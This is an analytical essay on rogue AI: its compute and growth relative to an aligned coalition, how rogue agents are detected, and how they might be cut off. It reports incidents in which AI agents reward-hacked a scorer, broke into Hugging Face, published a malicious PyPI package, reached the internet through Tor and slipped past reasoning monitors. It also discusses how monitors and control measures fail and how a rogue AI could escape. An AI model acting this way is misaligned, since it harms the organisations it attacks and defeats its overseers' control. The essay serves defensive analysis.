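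Human cooperation is probably the coalition's most uncertain advantage, because legal authority doesn't make people act. An infected television box still works, so its owner has little reason to spend an evening cleaning it, and its manufacturer may have stopped supporting it years ago. Such people are members of the coalition only in a weak sense, since they would oppose rogue AI but may do nothing to stop it.

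### What narrows the gap

Stolen weights would remove the coalition's lead in model quality, at least until the coalition trained a better model. But a stolen frontier model would be hard to host. According to Nolan, some of these models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights alone of a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 2.5 terabytes, which is the memory of at least 32 H100s. Watkins, a security expert quoted by Live Science, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself currently because it needs so many resources.

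That is convincing for replication across ordinary computers, but less so for a lineage with money. Thirty-two H100s, enough for one copy of the stolen model, rent for a little over $500,000 a year. The 12,000 in the fraud example could hold about 375 copies, each able to handle many conversations at once. But these copies would have to run in data centres, where the coalition has the most power to remove them. A rogue AI today therefore has to choose between a small model that it can hide on computers in people's homes and a large one that depends on a data-centre operator.

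Better open-weight models weaken that choice because they make unmonitored hardware more capable. If small models improve as fast as Zhou and Freeman expect, the hijacked fleet will become more capable without adding devices, though its computing power will still equal that of 40 H100s or fewer.

More efficient inference (running a trained model) has a similar effect. Suppose better software lets every chip do ten times as much work. The fleet of 40 H100s could then do what 400 do today, but the coalition's chips would improve just as much, so the ratio would stay the same. However, whether a rogue AI can do a task of fixed difficulty depends on its own capability, not on the ratio. Google buying more chips does not make an unpatched television box harder to break into. Once a model that fits on household devices can break into the box, the coalition's larger models help only if somebody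 uses them to patch or clean it.

Willing hosts could reduce the aligned side's advantage. Some people might run a rogue agent out of curiosity or sympathy, or for a share of its earnings. If 10,000 of them each lent it a gaming computer with a fifth of the power of an H100, it would have the equivalent of 2,000 H100s, or 50 times the computing power of the hijacked fleet. These volunteers would also reconnect it when it went offline and tell the internet provider that the traffic was their own.

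A state could give a rogue lineage far more than fraud could. A country with 1 per cent of the world's AI computing has about 200,000 H100 equivalents, and a tenth of that is more chips than $200 million from fraud would buy. The state could also supply electricity, bank accounts and legally registered companies, and refuse other countries' requests to shut the lineage down. It might do this because the lineage attacked its rivals, or because officials believed they could control it. If officials did control the lineage, it would be a state weapon rather than a rogue AI.

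### What a 1 per cent budget would buy

Most of the coalition's computing power is already in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the largest developers' chip use into research, training and inference. A cloud company that took chips away from inference would cut off customers who had paid for them. A developer that took them from research and training would risk falling behind a competitor. Each company also benefits when others hunt rogue AI, whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to leave the work to them.

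An enforcement budget of a few per cent of the stock is therefore more realistic than one close to the whole. The table shows what 1 per cent would be at the prices implied by Patel's figures. The power column for the three groups of data-centre chips is based on The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which reports that the January 2026 stock needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

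| | H100 equivalents | Rental value per year | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two million hijacked devices | 26 to 40 | $0.4 million to $0.7 million | about 10 megawatts |
| Rogue AI renting chips with $200 million from fraud | 12,000 | $200 million | about 8 megawatts |
| Enforcers with 1 per cent of the world's stock | 200,000 | $3.3 billion | about 130 megawatts |
| The world's stock | 20 million | $330 billion | about 13 gigawatts |

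The enforcers would have at least 5,000 times as much computing power as the hijacked fleet. A worm would need 10 billion household devices to match them, more than one for every person on Earth. Their advantage over the lineage that lived by fraud would be only about 17 to 1, or less than 2 to 1 if the lineage earned $2 billion a year instead of $200 million. Google could outmatch the $200 million lineage four to one with 1 per cent of its chips.

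These ratios overstate the enforcers' advantage, because a rogue lineage only has to run itself, while the enforcers have to search everyone else's computers for it. With 1 per cent of the world's chips, enforcers running models of the same size as everyone else's could read or write about one token for every hundred that other AI systems process. They would therefore have to sample, or use filters that need little computing power to decide what to examine more closely. Nearly all of their computing power would go on this search, since closing an account takes hardly any.

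In an emergency, the coalition could get more compute if developers paused training runs for a few weeks and lent the chips to the enforcers, which is much easier than cutting off customers. This would be a sensible response to a sudden outbreak that doubled every few hours. But most companies wouldn't be willing to pause training for long enough to outlast a lineage that doubles every few days or hides for months.

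The cost of a standing force also depends on the price of chips. If the rent on an H100 rose to Patel's $250,000 a year, the same 200,000 chips would cost $50 billion a year. The fraudsters' $200 million would rent only 800 chips at that price, so the enforcers would have 250 times as many. But somebody would have to keep paying 15 times as much for protection while the visible threat shrank.

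## Does holding most of the resources guarantee staying ahead?

The aligned coalition would keep its lead only if rogue AI did not grow faster. If rogue AI started with 1 per cent of the world's resources, grew about 5 per cent a year faster than the coalition and lost nothing to enforcers, it would draw level in about 92 years. With ten times that growth advantage, it would take about nine years. The main reason to expect rogue AI not to grow faster is that the coalition can use any method of growing that rogue AI can. This is doubtful mainly because the coalition would refuse to use some methods, or could not use them without giving up human control.

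### Why 99 per cent might stay 99 per cent

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control the rest. If the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence, all 100 players are in the same position. Each should then expect the same result, so the humans together should expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

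The 100 players are equal only under the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that humans with the same resources as an unaligned AI can match whatever it does to gain influence. Christiano meant flexible influence, which people can later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from game theory and doesn't refer to theft or spying. For example, if an unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can do the same for its owners.

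Christiano took the symmetry argument from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. The players in these games divide a fixed total under rules that treat everyone alike. A large coalition that knows how its rivals choose their moves can split into groups of the rivals' size and have each group choose in the same way. Each group can then expect the same share as the rivals. The coalition doesn't have to understand the world better than its rivals do, because any hidden fact that makes a strategy good or bad affects every group equally. Its groups choose independently, so they don't have to coordinate.

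The theorem guarantees half the total to a coalition with half the players, two-thirds to one with two-thirds, and so on in ever smaller steps. A majority that falls between two steps can get less than its size suggests. For example, suppose five people each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group divides. Two partners who always choose different colours will make money whatever the other three do, so the three lose money despite being the majority. At 99 to 1, the steps are so close together that the shortfall hardly matters.

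The argument that aligned groups with 99 per cent of the resources can expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence depends on three conditions. The aligned groups must be as skilled as the rogue one. The influence they gather must be usable for any goal, or it may not help with what they turn out to want. And the groups must be competing for shares of a total, because a group that can kill the others doesn't need to outgrow them. Even if all three conditions hold, 99 per cent is only an average. If the first group to strike took everything, and all 100 groups were equally ready to strike, humans would have a 1 per cent chance of losing everything rather than a guaranteed 99 per cent share.

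Taylor also saw a difficulty with copying a rival's strategy, because the best strategy depends on a player's circumstances. Hiding on television boxes may be an excellent strategy for a rogue AI, but a cloud company would gain nothing from it. The coalition would have to copy the rival's general method of turning its circumstances into resources, and Taylor left open how anyone could learn that method by watching the rival.

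### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered alignment itself the most important. If people can build capable AI but cannot make it pursue their goals, building it helps only someone whose goals match the ones such systems happen to have. Today's models fall short of equal skill in a more ordinary way, by doing sloppy work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes them overselling their work, playing down problems and claiming to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. An enforcer that declared a network clean after checking half of it could do more damage than a slow one. But a rogue lineage running on similar models would probably get the same sloppy work from its own copies, so it is unclear which side this hurts more.

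Some goals are also easier to pursue than others. In the comments on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden grouped several of the failures under this heading. Training an AI or building an institution to pursue a goal is easier when success is easy to measure. Simple goals are also easier to agree on, so unaligned AIs might combine efficiently while 99 human groups argue. Simple ideologies may win converts more easily than subtle values do. If an aligned AI's goal is to do whatever a certain person wants, a rival can redirect it by manipulating that person.

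Christiano was not very worried about coordination, because people can vote, divide the proceeds or hold lotteries to concentrate their influence. Wei Dai replied that coordination might stay hard. The incentives for enforcement support Wei Dai's view, since each cloud company would rather leave the hunt for rogue AIs to others, while copies descended from the same rogue AI may share a single goal.

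A group with most of the resources can also lose its lead because the real contest is not zero-sum. A group that cares little whether the world survives can take risks or make threats of destruction that others will not match. A small group can also leave a large one to provide public goods, such as preventing extinction, and put its own resources into growth.

People also want things besides influence, such as staying alive and talking to one another, and this gives an opponent ways to harm or manipulate them. They also spend most of their resources on living. If humans put a tenth of their resources into shaping the future and the AI puts in everything, an AI with 1 per cent of all resources contributes about 9 per cent of the total used for that purpose. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss that the majority might recover, for example by taxing savers. That is reasonable if the stock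 of resources is fixed, but if resources grow through reinvestment, the side that spends more on living loses ground every year.

Two of the eleven failures matter less here. The first is that each human generation has changed the values it inherited, so people in the past could not preserve their own, but Christiano is inclined to let later generations decide for themselves. The second is the possibility that civilisations like ours exist inside simulations, and he sees no obvious way this favours either side.

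Wei Dai's main objection was that an AI that accepts human correction has to respect its user's mistakes, including a failure to see why some resource is worth having. Similarly, a chess player facing a superhuman machine may notice that it is getting better positions, but can match it only by letting another machine choose every move. Christiano answered that users would ask their AI for something like money and continued control of it, rather than choosing each step themselves, and the AI would use everything an unaligned AI knows to get it.

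This depends on people being able to hand over the planning to aligned AI and still correct the plans. In policing they often can, because an official can approve a whole class of actions in advance, such as closing cloud accounts opened with stolen identities. This is harder with a new kind of attack, because the best response may be one that nobody has approved and few people would understand in time.

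Christiano concluded that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to act on. But in a poll on the post, 18 of the 23 readers who gave a probability put the chance that it is a good enough approximation below 50 per cent, and the median was 28 per cent. These are guesses from self-selected readers, but they show that interested people found the list of failures more persuasive than the conclusion.

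Rohin Shah, another commenter, expected humans to keep at least 99 per cent if they started with it, had solved alignment and did not fight among themselves. Shah was less sure how the world would get into that position. One route was that people would mostly solve alignment, but a few would build unaligned AI by accident or on purpose, which is the situation enforcer AI would face. The coalition would also have an option that the symmetry argument leaves out. Christiano points out that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority from using it.

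### How a small difference in growth adds up

Suppose both sides grow exponentially and the rogue side's growth rate is higher by a constant *d* per year. If it starts with 1 per cent, the ratio of its resources to the coalition's after *t* years is

(1/99) × exp(*dt*).

The two sides hold equal resources when exp(*dt*) reaches 99, which takes ln(99)/*d* years, or about 4.6/*d*. Growth that both sides share cancels out, so a boom in chip supply helps the coalition only if it gets more than its existing share of the new chips.

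If enforcers shut down or confiscate the rogue side's resources at a rate *m* per year, the exponent becomes (*d* − *m*)*t*, and the rogue share shrinks whenever *m* is greater than *d*. The lineage may still be growing then, but more slowly than the coalition. The table shows how long the rogue side takes to catch up if nobody removes any of its resources, and how much enforcers must remove to hold its share steady.

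| Rogue growth advantage, *d* | Years from 1 per cent to parity without removal | Removal needed each year to hold the share steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 1 per cent |
| 0.05 | 92 | 5 per cent |
| 0.5 | 9 | 39 per cent |
| 1 | 5 | 63 per cent |

A lineage would look unimportant for much of this time. At *d* = 0.5, it would take almost five years to grow from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, and a little over four more to reach half. A worm with one part in 500,000 of the world's computing would start 5,000 times smaller than a rogue side with 1 per cent, but at the same *d* it would take only about three times as long to reach half, 26 years instead of nine.

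The weakest part of this model is its assumption that *d* is constant. A worm that doubles every three days has a growth rate of about 84 per year. At that rate it would go from one part in 500,000 to parity in about two months, but it would run out of poorly defended devices long before then. After that, it could grow only as fast as people bought new ones or it learned to break into better-defended machines. The world's stock of AI computing tripled during 2025, by Josh You's estimate, so a lineage would have had to triple that year to keep its share. Over decades, what matters is the value of *d* after the easy targets are gone, and that could well be negative.

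The removal rate can change too, because *m* may fall once only the best-hidden copies are left.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves a similar result for a mixed population of AI systems that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned systems give a share of their resources to humans, and misaligned ones give none. The misaligned systems spread if the expected sanction (the chance of detection times the fraction of resources lost) is smaller than the share aligned systems give away.

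Suppose aligned AI gives away 10 per cent of its resources. Monitors that detect half of the misaligned variants and take 30 per cent of their resources impose an expected sanction of 15 per cent, so those variants die out. If the monitors detect only 30 per cent, the expected sanction falls to 9 per cent and the variants spread. Mohseni also counts the loss of customers from a misaligned system as a sanction, so outcompeting rogue AI can partly replace policing it. But if the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads among them. In the first example, misaligned variants would take over once they made up more than a third of the population.

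### What makes rogue AI grow faster or slower

The alignment tax is the most obvious reason for *d* to be positive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) divides this tax into the part that comes from getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal and the part that comes from the goal itself. Better technical methods could eliminate the first part but would not eliminate the second, because an AI that refuses to lie, as intended, still loses the deals that only a liar could make. Obeying the law is also a disadvantage, since an aligned AI has to pay for the chips and electricity that a worm steals.

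Waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of an AI's time as the AI gets faster. An agent that works for an hour and then waits ten minutes for approval spends a seventh of its time waiting. A model ten times as fast does the same work in six minutes and still waits ten, so it is idle more than 60 per cent of the time. The coalition can reduce this loss by giving the agent other work while it waits.

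Spending on human welfare also reduces the coalition's growth rate more when AI can grow quickly. An economy of AI systems that would grow at a rate of 0.2 a year if it reinvested everything would grow at 0.15 if it gave a quarter of its output to people. A rogue competitor that reinvested everything would then have a *d* of 0.05. If full reinvestment could triple the economy every year, giving people 45 per cent of output would make *d* about 0.5. The coalition would be reluctant to cut this spending, since it is much of the reason for having aligned AI.

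Alignment may also help AI systems grow. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that alignment research is probably key to keeping a competitive edge, so the alignment tax could be negative. This is plausible for paid work, because customers want software that does what they asked. The argument is less relevant to rogue AI that steals its resources and has no customers.

People can also give aligned systems an advantage by choosing which systems to help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages whose members share software and hardware, so one fault can bring many of them down together. In this model, if people mainly restore the systems that have served them, alignment can be a net advantage in the long run even though it slows reproduction in normal times. But people have to recognise which systems have served them, and the AI has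 to need their help. The advantage shrinks when AI can repair itself, as a worm that reinstalls itself already does, or when a limited amount of human help has to cover too many systems.

Rogue AI's handicaps, such as its lack of legal standing and its need to hide, could make *d* negative. Theft is wasteful for society, but the thief may still come out ahead, so its inefficiency is not necessarily another handicap. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that does better by stealing from humans than by trading with them unless a government can impose credible sanctions. If its victims can flee, it may take only part of what they have so that they stay and keep producing, but it still never trades.

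These handicaps therefore depend largely on enforcement. For example, having to hide handicaps a rogue AI only while someone is looking for it. The alignment tax does not depend on enforcement in this way. If the coalition cut its enforcement budget because rogue AI had become rare, *m* would fall and *d* would rise at the same time.

Lo and Zhao find, however, that when humans judge AI behaviour imperfectly, very strong penalties can favour systems that fake compliance or evade control. Genuine compliance wins only when penalties are strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour but not so strong that faking or evasion works better. This matters most for AI systems that still have owners and could either comply or go rogue. A lineage that is already rogue has little reason to comply at any level of punishment, and the more resources it puts into evasion, the slower it grows.

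### Values that care only about growth

Carlsmith asks whether good values could lose even after people have solved technical alignment. He assumes that AI does all the work and that human values direct some of it. A standard imaginary opponent is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Humans can match it, because both sides gather resources the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end. Both also want to avoid wasting resources on the race, so they have a reason to make a treaty.

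An AI with "locust-like" values wants to grow and consume as fast as possible as an end in itself. Carlsmith's example is a race to settle the universe, in which a competitor can reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster by burning up an entire galaxy. An AI that wants to make paperclips would refuse because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and humans would refuse because they want to live there. The locust-like AI would burn the galaxy and move on. No treaty could stop it, because it values the race that the others want to avoid.

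Carlsmith admits that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he could pick the most troublesome values possible. Actual competition might never produce them. He also doubts that a world of locusts would be entirely worthless, because its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. He still thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be very bad. A commenter on the talk was less worried and put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. By that estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value.

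As a remedy, Carlsmith considers stopping such agents from arising or restraining them while they are weak. This also frightens him, because a power able to do it could become tyrannical or prevent all change. If the coalition can switch locusts off, it does not need a treaty with them, and the share model suggests that the amount it must remove could be modest. Suppose wastefulness makes locusts grow 1 per cent faster in an economy that triples every year. Then *d* is about 0.011, and enforcers could hold the locusts' share steady by removing just over 1 per cent of the locusts' resources a year.

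Early policing would therefore deal with a slight growth advantage as long as the locusts stayed within reach, but in space they might not. If a ship left at close to the speed of light, no pursuer could catch it, and *m* would be close to zero until somebody already at the destination could stop it. Enforcers would have to prevent every such launch.

Policing would also miss locust-like values in systems that are not rogue. A company's AI might obey its owners completely, reinvest every dollar and spend nothing on human welfare beyond what the law requires. Enforcer AI would have no reason to shut that system down, yet the system would outgrow more generous competitors. An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that the first locusts would be only half locusts, and he replied that capitalism may already create pressure towards such values. Christiano's tax on savers would weaken that pressure,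 but the coalition would have to impose it on its own members.

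## How would rogue AI be found and told apart from other AI?

Every rogue AI leaves traces, because it has to run on somebody's chips and communicate over somebody's network. But legitimate AI leaves most of the same traces, and no single organisation sees them all. A system is rogue if nobody entitled to direct it controls it, which no sensor measures. In several incidents in 2026, people saw signs of misbehaving AI agents weeks before anyone understood what the signs meant.

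### The traces and who can see them

| Trace | Who can see it | Innocent activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | Cloud companies, owners of hijacked devices | A customer's ordinary AI work, a faulty device |
| Payments | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | A small firm paying for servers |
| Network traffic | Internet providers, companies' security teams | Large downloads, privacy software |
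| Accounts | Email, telephone and software-hosting companies | People using pseudonyms, authorised agents |
| Harm to victims | The victims, police, security firms | Crimes committed by people |

The traces a lineage leaves depend on what hardware it runs on and where it gets its model. A lineage that rents chips has to pay every month, while a worm running on television boxes doesn't pay anyone. If an agent rents its model over the internet, the model's provider also has a record of everything the agent reads and writes, unlike with a replicator that carries its own weights.

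During a test in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for the number, failed, and eventually found a free email provider. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real computers had run it. Several companies each saw part of this activity, but none of those parts led anyone to Claude.

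In another test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first noticed trouble in its network traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security staff saw on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July, and one had tried to get malicious code into a public software project, whose human maintainer refused it. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time. Tor traffic stood out partly because research machines rarely need it, so the same traffic from a household connection would be much weaker evidence of a rogue AI.

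### What identifiers would add

One proposal is to give each AI agent an identifier, like a car's number plate. An agent would present a digitally signed credential when it opened an account or used a website. The signature would show which company or person is responsible for the agent, so the website's operator could contact them with a complaint.

When AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the attacker was a system of autonomous agents, but Hugging Face did not know which model they ran on or whom to contact. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. Even identifiers for AI agents might not have helped, because these agents used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet, and an agent using a person's login looks like that person.

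A missing identifier proves little, because hobby projects, older software and agents from countries outside the scheme would lack one too. Suppose that 100 of the world's 10 million agents are rogue and that half of the legitimate ones carry identifiers. About 1 in 50,000 agents without an identifier would then be rogue, compared with 1 in 100,000 of all agents. If 99 per cent of legitimate agents carried identifiers, the figure would rise to about 1 in 1,000. Searching only the agents without identifiers would then be much quicker, but lacking one would still be a poor reason to shut an agent down.

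### Why most alarms would be false

When rogue agents are rare, even an accurate detector's alarms can nearly all be false. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Among the same 10 million agents, it would catch 99 of the 100 rogue ones and flag about 10,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

Enforcers who shut down everything the detector flagged would stop about 100 legitimate agents for each rogue one. Having people investigate each alarm instead would take about 1,700 hours at ten minutes per alarm, and a detector that ran daily could produce a new batch of alarms the next day.

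A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would confirm 98 of the 99 true alarms and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. Of the 108 alarms left, 91 per cent would be right, but the second check would miss one more rogue agent.

It is hard to design two checks whose mistakes are unrelated. Security firms, for example, use AI agents to break into their clients' computers with permission, and any two checks that look for break-ins will both flag these agents. If 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms came from such authorized break-ins, about 1,100 alarms would remain after the second check, and only 9 per cent of them would be correct. A better second check would use different evidence, for example by asking the computer's owner whether anyone had permission to attack it.

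The 99 per cent catch rate may also be misleading, because copies from the same lineage are similar, so a detector that misses one will probably miss many others. The 1 per cent of agents it misses could then belong to the lineage that grows.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another on a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's internal store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages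 and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They already had a way to work out the answers, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when the language models it uses to sort security alerts connected several signals that pointed to a break-in. The agents first ran commands on its servers on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the agents to the attack only on 20 July, a day after an alarm about its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest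 discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that none of the agents had alerted OpenAI.

OpenAI had seen signs eight weeks before it made the connection. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using the package store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. They decided that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the store failed under the agents' activity, and the next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

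The alarms worked on at least two occasions, but people misjudged what they meant. The leaders who handled the July failure did not realise that agents were communicating on a board or understand why it mattered. Facts that one team knew in May did not reach the people who needed them in July, even though everyone involved worked for the same company. Enforcers would have to combine evidence from banks, cloud companies and internet providers that compete with one another and owe their customers privacy.

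OpenAI also had AI monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flag signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the monitors it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate probably benefits from hindsight, because by the time it made the estimate, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved.

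Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A false alarm inside one company delays an experiment, but applying the same rule to the 10,000 legitimate agents in the base-rate example would interrupt the work of thousands of strangers.

In one way this was an easy case, because OpenAI owned the machines and kept records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The agents tried to disguise some of their actions in these records, but METR found that this was meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Enforcers tracking a worm across other people's television boxes would not own the machines or have such records.

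### Searching the records afterwards

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

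*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations Claude broke into had not noticed, and that Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Claude had used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, so ordinary security monitoring could have caught it. Victims therefore can't be relied on to report attacks, and those with the weakest defences may be the least likely to do so.

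In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A broad filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious.

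Anthropic's search shows that a filter that uses little compute, followed by a more careful check, can work on an enormous scale. It doesn't establish how many incidents such a search misses, because Anthropic already knew about the four it found. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. Claude had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. Monitors that rely on a suspect model's own account don't provide an independent check.

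Outsiders can search public websites for traces of AI agents without access to any company's records. Reuters reported that in late August Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki for programmers. The agents, apparently OpenAI's, had been using the wiki as a message board. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a human moderator had noticed the early edits almost three months earlier, on 2 June, and cleaned them up as spam. The moderator had no reason to suspect a swarm of agents.

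After the researchers published their findings, others knew what to look for. Fortune (2026) reported within days that independent researchers had identified several more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new ones. Sharing evidence quickly therefore helps defenders, at least until rogue agents change their behaviour.

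### Using AI to investigate AI

METR's three investigators had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators' agents missed a large amount of data for one early chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious.

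METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. It judged that careful people with enough time would have made far fewer mistakes, but people could not have read the material in the time available. Using a model from a different developer would make the check more independent, although models trained on similar data may still share blind spots.

When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Anthropic's researchers later used in their worm experiment, on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. METR encountered the same filters, but OpenAI removed them for METR's investigators. Developers could give other trusted defenders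 similar access in advance, so that they don't lose time during an attack.

### Were these systems rogue?

Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. The word suggests a machine with its own plans, but these agents were trying to complete tasks that companies had given them, in test environments the companies had failed to secure. Anthropic argued similarly in July, describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

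Anthropic later became more critical of its models, concluding after further tests that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers edited the PyPI transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Moody is therefore right about motive, but the models' behavior was at fault as well as the test environments.

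Most of these agents don't count as rogue under the definition based on control, even though it ignores motive. They broke out of their limits and into other people's computers, but they didn't fully escape, because they ran on machines that OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI could switch off, and they stopped when somebody did. The incidents are good evidence of how slowly people notice misbehaving agents, but much weaker evidence of how a self-sustaining lineage would behave.

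A victim cannot easily tell these cases apart. OpenAI's agents looked to Hugging Face much as a criminal's agents or a rogue lineage would have. The two companies identified the agents by comparing credentials and tracing the activity to OpenAI. Tracing a rogue lineage might lead only to a hijacked television box whose owner knew nothing about it.

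## How would rogue AI be cut off and shut down?

Companies could close a rogue AI's accounts within minutes of identifying it, which would stop one that rents its model or its chips. A rogue AI that runs an open-weight model on hijacked devices doesn't need those accounts, so defenders would have to clean or disconnect the devices themselves. Botnets are the closest precedent. Police and security firms have often taken control of botnets from the criminals who ran them, but they have been much worse at cleaning the infected machines.

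### The available means

The table runs from the mildest measure to the most severe. The speeds are rough estimates for a target that defenders have already identified.

| Means | Who can do it | Speed | Cost to bystanders | Effect on open weights on scattered devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts and model access | AI companies, email and software-hosting firms | Minutes | Small, unless they cut off the wrong customer | Almost none |
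| Freezing payments | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, courts | Hours to weeks | Some innocent customers lose access to money | None if the lineage steals what it needs |
| Revoking cloud capacity | Cloud companies | Minutes | Mistakes stop a customer's work | Removes only rented copies |
| Patching machines | Software makers, device owners | Days to years | Restarts and occasional faults | Blocks one way in, but leaves existing copies running |
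| Seizing servers | Police with court orders | Months of preparation | Legitimate sites on the same servers go offline | Little, unless copies depend on a central server |
| Entering machines to clean them | Police with warrants | Months of preparation, then days | Loss of privacy, some broken devices | Works where police can get in |
| Shutting down networks | Internet providers, governments | Minutes for one household, unknown for the world | Severe | Slows spread, but copies keep running |

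Closing accounts would work best against personality replicators, which rent their models from AI companies. A lineage with accounts at several companies could switch to another when one closed its account, so the companies would have to warn each other quickly.

Freezing a rogue AI's money takes effect more slowly, because its copies keep running until their prepaid server rental ends. Banks can freeze accounts, and the issuers of some dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze coins. Nobody can freeze bitcoin whose owner holds the private key, although an exchange can refuse to convert it.

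A cloud company could shut down thousands of rogue AI copies at once if they were running on its rented servers, but it might not want to. In The Rogue Replication Timeline, Alvin Anestrand's variant of the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, a cloud company notices that several customers paying in cryptocurrency are probably a highly capable AI. Reporting them would probably mean confiscation without compensation, so the company or one of its employees copies the model's weights and sells them on the dark web. This incentive not to report is realistic, but governments could weaken it by compensating companies for what they lose when they report a rogue customer. Copies running on chips outside commercial clouds are harder to shut down, and METR doubted that authorities could shut down well-hidden clusters of these chips.

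### What botnet takedowns achieved

The operator of a botnet usually sends it instructions from a few servers, and most takedowns target these. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, was designed to withstand such takedowns. Every day, each infected Windows computer generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried them in search of new instructions. Defenders had to block every address on the list, because the worm's author needed to register only one.

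According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated its lists of addresses. An informal alliance of software companies, academics and the organisations that run internet addresses then began registering or blocking those addresses in advance.

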